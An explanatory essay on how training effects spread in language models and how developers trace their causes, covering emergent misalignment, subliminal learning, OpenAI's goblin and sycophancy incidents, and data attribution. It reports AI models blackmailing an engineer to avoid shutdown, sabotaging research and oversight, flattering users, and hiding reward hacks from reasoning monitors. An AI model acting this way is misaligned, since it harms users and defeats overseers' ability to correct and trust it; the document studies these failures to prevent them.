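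The history supports LeCun, within limits. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, varied its parts one at a time, and used what he learned to roughly double the efficiency of full-sized ones. His method closely resembles tuning a large model by experimenting on small ones. Simon and colleagues also cite the steam engine as a hopeful precedent, because the theory it prompted went on to explain much more than engines.

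But steam engine boilers also exploded, and inspection helped with that problem where thermodynamics did not. Thermodynamics sets a limit on how much work an engine can get out of heat, but it is little help in finding a weak seam in an iron plate. Under an 1852 law, American inspectors filled steamboat boilers with water at more than their working pressure to see if they held. That test needed no deep theory, because a boiler that survives a high pressure should survive a lower one. Nobody knows how to test a language model this way. Its inputs do not lie on a scale from gentle to severe, so passing a hard test does not guarantee that it will pass an easier one. For example, one model could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son.

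The analogy supports LeCun's claim that people may build useful things before they understand them, and Rahimi had conceded nearly as much. Rahimi objected to where people use such things, and the early history of the steam engine gives reason to share his concern.

### When the output can be checked

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) offers a way to decide when the lack of an explanation matters. It draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery, in which people come up with ideas by any means, and justification, in which they show that an idea is true. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, provided that experiments support it. Duede argues that a claim is likewise no weaker for coming from an opaque network, as long as its justification comes from somewhere else.

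His main example is a theorem about knots. Mathematicians describe knots with both geometric and algebraic quantities, and they suspected that the two kinds were linked. A team trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing, so there was probably a link. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network was to each geometric quantity and found that three mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the result. The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem's truth does not depend on why the network's predictions were accurate.

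Duede's condition is not met when the output is the claim or the decision. If a doctor treats a patient based on a network's reading of a scan, there is no separate proof that the reading is right, and the doctor must rely mainly on the network's record on earlier scans. Duede thinks such a record usually falls short of the standard of justification in science. That standard may be too strict for medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone knew how they worked. But those trials tested the drugs on patients much like the ones who later took them, and a hospital may not have that assurance about a network if its scanners or patients differ from those behind the network's record.

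Some of what a language model produces is easy to check and some is not, sometimes within one conversation. A programmer can run the code a model writes, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof regardless of who or what produced it. But code can pass every test the programmer thought of and still have a security hole. A summary of a long contract is harder to check, because doing so properly means reading the contract. A bank customer could check a fee quoted by a chatbot against the price list, but most people ask the chatbot to avoid looking it up themselves.

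## Why does training for one thing change behaviour elsewhere?

Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee, so the bank fine-tunes the model on a few thousand correct answers. A programmer can fix a wrong rate in a payroll program by correcting one line, but the model has no single line that sets the fee. The weights that produce its answers about fees also help produce its answers about mortgages, medicine and everything else, so correcting the answers about fees changes other answers too, usually by too little for anyone to notice.

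In the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, training that raises the output for (1, 1) also raises it for (1, 0), because both inputs use w₁. The output for (1, −1) stays the same because the two weights increase equally and their effects cancel out. An update therefore spreads to another input to the extent that both depend on the same weights in the same way. The neural tangent kernel measures this for two particular inputs, but no one can calculate it for everything users might type.

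Developers rely on this spread because they can collect examples of only a tiny share of the requests a model will receive, and a model that learned nothing beyond those examples would be useless. But they can't be sure what else the model will learn. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

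Training examples often fit several rules, as they did for the small models that learned to move the wrong verb when forming a question. If every answer in a dataset contains bad advice about cars, the data fit the rule "give bad advice about cars", but also "give bad advice" and "harm the person who is asking". These rules lead to different answers only on questions that the dataset doesn't contain.

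### Insecure code and bad car advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not warn the user about it. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese press summary of the January 2026 journal version, gives the main figures. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Some of its philosophical answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

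One control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code itself can't explain the effect. In the original data, the answers harmed people who had asked for help, whereas in the control they gave people what they wanted. Someone who checked only the code for security holes would have rated the two datasets as equally bad.

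Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to ordinary advice. For each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned models on each kind of answer, using three random seeds, and tested them on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

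Training on every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The grading may explain part of that difference, because it excluded absurd answers, which were more common after training on obvious errors.

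Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for writing incorrect answers. A score carries far less information than a full answer to imitate, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that a narrow solution exists, but that reaching it required adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which discourages changes to the model's other predictions. The broad solution had a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances, which may help explain why models adopt it.

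A toy example shows how training can favour the general solution. Suppose one weight, g, makes all advice more harmful, another weight, c, affects only car advice, and the harmfulness of car advice is 3g + c. Both weights start at 0, and the training target is a harmfulness of 1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves g to 0.3 and c to 0.1, which fits the target exactly. Nine tenths of the change came through g, so health advice is now more harmful too. Setting g to 0 and c to 1 would fit just as well, but gradient descent makes larger changes to weights that have more effect on the output.

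Real models do not have two weights this tidy, but pretraining could have given them something like g. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched pretraining text for the origin of internal features that drive the effect. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### How general is the effect?

Some models are much less susceptible to emergent misalignment than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. The models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and preserved more than 90 percent of task performance. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in all four models it tested, with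 each of three datasets.

Such counts are hard to compare because they depend on the model, the data, the training settings and the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and thirteen datasets under one procedure. Models with the same score on Betley-8, a commonly used test, could differ in how they misbehaved. A test also has to distinguish misalignment from lost ability, since fine-tuning can make a model incoherent without making it misaligned.

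The datasets are also artificial, since a company's real post-training data are unlikely to consist of 6,000 wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent. About 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

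Training can also have side effects that are less dramatic than emergent misalignment but still matter. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, getting high scores without doing the work properly. These models became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly malicious. A test that looked only for openly malicious answers, such as talk of robbing banks, would have missed this change.

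### Preferences hidden in numbers

A careful reader could see that something was wrong with the insecure code, but the data look harmless in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Tang, Anand and Paulo studied this effect in Pythia models, where a student model picks up a teacher's favourite animal from sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its preference through an instruction that the student never saw, and removed everything except numbers and separators from the data. The student still sometimes gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

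Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. In the Pythia experiments, it shrank as the two models' histories diverged.

An example with two weights shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a network's "animal" output is w₁ and its "number" output is w₁ + w₂. The teacher starts with both weights at 0 and acquires its animal preference when w₁ rises to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that also starts at (0, 0) is trained only to match the teacher's number output, with a learning rate of 0.5. One step moves its weights to (0.5, 0.5), so its number output matches the teacher's and its animal output rises to 0.5, half the teacher's preference.

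A second student starts at (0, 3). It has no preference either, but its number output is 3. One step towards the teacher's 1 takes it to (−1, 2), which matches the number but moves the animal output the wrong way. Matching the numbers reproduced part of the preference in the first student because the preference was all that separated it from the teacher, whereas the second student's numbers differed mostly because of where it started.

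The effect seems fragile in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. For a block of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-8 add-on has 64,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full block.

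Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After the model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training cut the share from 50 to about 13 percent. Another open model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

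Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This conclusion may be too strong, because they studied small open models with harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

Even a fragile effect is a problem for anyone trying to judge a dataset by reading it. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the preference passed through the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. A person can't identify these tokens by reading the numbers, because that requires knowing how the two models would have continued the sequence.

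### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Developers can also use the spread of training effects to improve a model. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

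| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model does not misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

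The second and third rows are the most informative comparison, because both sets of examples show the model behaving well in the same kind of situation. They differ in the quality of the reasoning in the answers, which had a far larger effect than the good behaviour alone.

The advice data looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training directly on cases like the tests lowered the test scores for misbehaviour but did not improve results on separate audits. A developer who relied on the test would have a better score without a generally better model, and would have lost a way of detecting the problem.

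Unfamiliar examples did little on their own. Claude drafted each answer in the advice data and then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training. The context of an answer also mattered, as it did with the security class. Good answers reduced misbehaviour more when they came after an instruction in the training text to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals.

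Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. They think this happens because, when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and much of that text is science fiction. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

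They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why documents worked better than conversations. The improvements also may not survive harmful training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, pretraining text about AI affected models' initial behaviour, but models that started out better behaved still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets and presented the techniques that had worked surprisingly well, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. By December, Anthropic was also investigating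 cases in which its models had attacked real computer systems.

### Can anyone predict the spread?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal values that a model computed for each test question before narrow fine-tuning, and used them to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted these values in similar ways for training and test questions, which would be expected if both depend on many of the same weights. Making such predictions requires access to the model's internals and a list of the questions that might be affected.

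In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, mainly by reading the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured changes in 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before seeing the result, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure in a given model.

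The researchers scored forecasters on how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 50 percent. Leading language models given a sample of the data scored between 48 and 65 percent. Models asked to predict the effects on themselves scored 45 percent.

A system designed for the task reached 80 percent. It used one language model to search the dataset for corrupting patterns and another to rate how consistently these would push a model towards each failure. A simple formula then combined the ratings with how often that failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. The formula relied almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, whether or not it matched the failure in question. The data therefore contain a good deal of information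 about how a model will behave, but even very capable readers tend to miss it without a method for finding it.

The forecasts are not yet good enough to rely on. The system was right about 70 percent of the time on a test set in which half the cases were real increases, but real increases made up only about 22 percent of the original cases. If it is equally accurate on cases with and without a real increase, then out of 100 original cases it would raise about 39 alarms, only 15 of them correct, and miss 7 real increases.

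Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious conversations from UltraChat, a dataset that developers use for post-training. All the conversations had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining conversations usually showed less misalignment than models trained on the full dataset. In longer, open-ended conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

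The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, so they provide little evidence about pretraining or large-scale reinforcement learning. Every forecast also concerned a failure the researchers had already thought of. Few people reading 6,000 pieces of insecure code in 2024 would have asked whether a model trained on them would recommend enslaving humanity. Chen and colleagues propose forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, but have not yet tested this.

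## Can a model's behaviour be traced back to its cause in training?

Nobody can reliably predict what a round of training will change, so developers often learn of a side effect only when someone notices it in a finished model. They then have to work backwards to find the cause. In 2026 OpenAI published an unusually full account of one such search, which looked for the origin of a mostly harmless habit.

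### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. Nobody at OpenAI was especially alarmed at the time. A before-and-after comparison like this cannot show which of the many changes in a new model caused the rise.

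Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called "Nerdy", produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had been repeating an internet fashion, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. The instructions in Nerdy's system prompt to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness explained part of the pattern. But mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

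OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with attempts at the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it was higher for the attempts with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets that the company audited. Comparing attempts at the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely turned up in tasks with generous scores. It does not show that the words themselves raised the reward, since those attempts may also have been more playful in other ways. This hardly matters for the model's habits, because the training update makes everything in a high-scoring attempt more probable, including any mention of goblins.

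A slight advantage can compound over training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 5 percent. After 100 rounds, the odds are about 130 times as high, and roughly one answer in nine mentions a goblin.

This would explain the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the ones elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Because the reward applied only when the prompt was present, the company says, more cautiously than elsewhere, that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread, much as bad advice about cars did in laboratory experiments. But something else in the training could have raised both rates. Repeating that stage without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right, but OpenAI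 reports no such run.

The company also suspects a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so if the rewarded outputs contain a tic, the model learns it again by imitation and produces it more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The conditions for a loop therefore existed, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

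OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. The drop is weak evidence about training, because the Nerdy setting had produced two thirds of the goblins and removing it would have reduced them whatever the cause. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is better evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins, which did not change the weights that made them likely.

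### An update that flattered its users

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious problem much faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two days later, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could restore that version without knowing the cause of the problem because it still had the old weights.

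The rollback is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which part of the update was. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It highlighted a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

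A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary reward gives a balanced answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings average 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the primary reward counts for 90 percent of the total, the balanced answer scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.53. If it counts for 70 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.57, and training starts to favour flattery. Neither reward has changed, so an engineer who inspected each one separately would find no difference.

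Testing every combination of just three changes, including none, would take eight versions of the model. OpenAI reported no such experiment, so its explanation is still a plausible hypothesis. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had found that statement thin but welcomed the second, which he compared to "a good outage postmortem" in *2nd May 2025* (2025). The comparison suits the account of how the company's review failed better than the account of the cause, because engineers who investigate an outage can often reproduce it.

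The review failed partly because flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins. A word search can find those mentions, but someone has to judge whether praise was deserved. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

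### A penalty in the wrong place

Reasoning models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a mistake in the set-up let a penalty for such shortcuts reach the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As the run went on, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

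If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a great improvement while the problem got worse. A symptom that is easy to count can therefore mislead, especially when training acts on it directly.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a comparison with the suspected cause removed. One pair of runs can't rule out chance, and the comparison doesn't explain why the hacks became more common, because it covers only what the model wrote about them. It still supports Google's conclusion more directly than any single piece of evidence in the goblin case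 supports the conclusion drawn there.

### Retraining without one example

In these investigations, the possible causes were a few rewards and updates. Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which of possibly billions of training examples were responsible for an output. In principle, this can be done by removing one example, training the model again and seeing what changes. Testing each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 further training runs.

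Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They asked how the trained model would shift if one example counted very slightly more in training, which a formula can answer without any retraining:

influence = −(test gradient) × H⁻¹ × (training gradient)

- The training gradient is the slope of the loss on the training example with respect to every weight. It shows which way that example pushes the weights.
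- H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures with a row and a column for every weight. It shows how quickly the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push into a distance, because the other examples resist movement more in steep directions than in flat ones.
- The test gradient is the slope of the loss on the output under investigation. It shows how much that output depends on each weight.

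A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would raise the test loss. Removing the example from a training set of n examples should then lower the test loss by about the influence divided by n.

Suppose a model y = wx has 100 training examples, all with x = 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the targets average 3, so training settles at w = 3. One example has a target of 13, which may be a typing error. Its gradient is 3 − 13 = −10, and the curvature of the loss is 1. For a test example with x = 1 and a target of 2, the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The training example's influence on the test loss is therefore −1 × 1 × (−10) = 10, so removing it should lower the test loss by 10/100, or 0.1. Retraining without it would move w to about 2.90 and lower the test loss from 0.5 to 0.404, a drop of 0.096, so the formula gives nearly the right answer without a second training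 run.

### Why the formula struggles with large networks

The first obstacle is the size of the Hessian, whose number of entries is the square of the number of weights. It has about 18 million entries for Karpathy's tiny model of names and about 10²³ for the largest K2 model, which is far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by calculating only its effect on a particular gradient. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched what happened when they removed examples and retrained. Methods for language models simplify the Hessian further, for example by ignoring most of the interactions between weights.

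The second obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. The network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ doesn't meet this assumption. On its single training example, every pair of weights with the same sum has the same loss, so the curvature is zero in one direction. Inverting H would require dividing by zero, so H⁻¹ does not exist. The formula also ignores the starting weights, which determined the weights this network ended up with.

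*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that large networks have many such directions, and some in which the loss curves downwards. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers can add a small amount of artificial curvature so that the inverse exists, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining. Even that effect may be the wrong thing to look for. If a thousand web pages give the same wrong fee, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page has nearly zero influence although together they cause the model's error.

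In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method for the first time to language models with more than 810 million parameters. They analysed four models, the largest with 52 billion. Because the method takes a lot of computation, all four were smaller than the assistant whose answers the researchers were studying, and the patterns of influence varied a good deal with model size. The models had also only been pretrained. As Grosse and colleagues wrote, their results bear on how a response came to be in a model's initial repertoire, not on why the finished assistant chose it over another. A customer complaining about a response would usually want to know why the assistant chose it.

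### Do the highest-scoring examples contain the cause?

In most studies at this scale, researchers cannot check their answers, because nobody knows the true source of what a model learned. To identify the source, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If the second models lacked an ability that the first had, the missing sentences had presumably supplied it. The researchers then checked how many of the ten examples with the highest influence came from the removed sentences.

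The share reached 86 percent for one grammatical pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts it was at most 35 percent, and at most 26 percent for models trained on Wikipedia. With the most consistent method overall, 66 percent of the top examples for a Wikipedia fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for example Paris but not France. Such a sentence may have helped, since a model that gives "Paris" a higher probability will also answer "Paris" more often, but nobody could cite it as a source for the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

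Removing the relevant sentences also reduced accuracy less than one might expect, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts with enough support in Wikipedia. The filters probably missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes guess right from related facts. Still, if a model can get a fact right after the sentences that express it are removed from its training data, there may be no good answer to the question of which document taught it that fact. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed and small models, so larger models may behave differently.

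*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers change the data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the finished model slightly towards and away from one of its own outputs, then see which training examples' losses change most. Their method beat earlier ones, but they still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

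### Following the whole run backwards

Influence functions cover only the end of training. A newer approach uses the chain rule to work back through every update and measure how the final output would change if each example had counted slightly more at the step where it appeared. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the result a metagradient, "a gradient taken through the entire training procedure".

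The calculation is short for the earlier run of y = wx, in which targets of 1 and then 3, with a learning rate of 0.5, took w from 0 to 1.75. Counting the second example slightly more would raise the final weight at a rate of 1.25. The rate for the first example is 0.25, because the second step halves its contribution. In this case, removing either example would lower the final weight by exactly that example's rate. Without the first example w would end at 1.5, and without the second at 0.5.

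The same arithmetic shows two limits. Removing each example separately lowers w by amounts that add up to 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 1.75, so the effect of removing a group is not always the sum of the individual effects. Reversing the order of the examples can also reverse an example's effect. If the example with target 3 comes first, removing the one with target 1 raises the final weight by 0.25 instead of lowering it by 0.25.

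*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore asks about one specific model, with the starting weights and data order held fixed. If these vary, the paper points out, some of the variation between models comes from chance, and no method could attribute that part to the data. To test a prediction, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly by loss. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch.

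| Study | Training that the method covered | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter language model | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | Whole run of an 86-million-parameter model | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | 25 steps of an 86-million-parameter model | 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 400 steps of an 86-million-parameter model | −0.08 |
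| Lee and colleagues | 100 steps of a 152-million-parameter model, at four points | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Ilyas and Engstrom's method was a large improvement over older ones, which did no better than guessing on the same fine-tuning task. But it takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be rerun for each output that someone wants to explain. For the largest K2 model, explaining a single output would take several times the computation of the original training run.

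Over a full pretraining run it also broke down numerically. As Lee and colleagues worked backwards, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies it by about 10⁵³, while a standard 32-bit number can hold only about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45 percent of the scores were not usable numbers. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but they barely predicted the effect of retraining. The method worked over short stretches that began at a saved checkpoint. (The 400-step stretch also used smaller batches, so its length may not be the only reason for its failure.)

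The scores for individual blocks of text did not help predict another run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the learning rule, the new ranking of the blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across whole kinds of data did carry over. The clearest result came from deleting data and training further from a point where the model was just starting to solve the test problems. The model reached 148 correct answers out of 200 when randomly chosen blocks were removed, but got none right when worked examples were removed instead. Those examples had the same format as the test, so some of what the model lost may have been the format rather than the arithmetic.

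It therefore seems more realistic to ask which kind of data caused an ability than which document did. Knowing the kind of data would help a developer choose training data, but it would be less useful to a writer who wants to know whether one book contributed to a model's output.

### Searching the training data

When the training data are available, anyone can search them. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, finds long passages in the answers of the institute's open OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds. It can show that a striking phrase was copied, or that a false claim was already on a website in the training data.

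A match between a model's output and its training data can show where the text appears, but not what caused the output. Lee and colleagues call such matching "corroborative" and distinguish it from attribution that estimates what the model would have done without a given training example. The model might have written the same sentence without the matching page, and a page that did affect the answer may share no phrase with it. OpenAI's search for goblins in its fine-tuning data has the same limitation.

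Keyword search is still a useful check on more elaborate methods. Sindlinger and colleagues compared influence functions with BM25, a standard search method that scores documents by the words they share with a query. For sentences with reflexives such as "himself", BM25 found relevant examples every time, while the best influence method found them 30 percent of the time. For facts, the influence methods did better when a right answer was compared with a wrong one.

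The methods disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith might choose whichever one supports their claim about the influence of some data. A company that wanted to deny using a writer's work would have a reason to do this, as would a writer who wanted payment for it.

### Which causes can developers find?

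The goblin case was easier for OpenAI to trace because the symptom was a single word, it was concentrated in one setting, and only a few rewards could have caused it. A chatbot's wrong answer about a bank fee has none of these advantages. It may occur once in thousands of conversations, worded slightly differently each time, and it may depend on many ordinary, accurate pages about fees.

The company also had records that it needed and that finished weights cannot replace: the attempts from reinforcement learning and their scores, and how often goblins appeared at different points in training. The short-window method of Lee and colleagues likewise needs a checkpoint saved near the period of interest, and even the K2 team deleted most of its older checkpoints.

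Reruns are more practical for post-training than for pretraining. A developer with enough hardware could repeat a few days of reinforcement learning without the reward suspected of causing the behaviour, though it would need several runs to rule out chance. Causes in post-training, where the suspected causes lay in both of OpenAI's cases, are therefore much easier to confirm than causes in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining.

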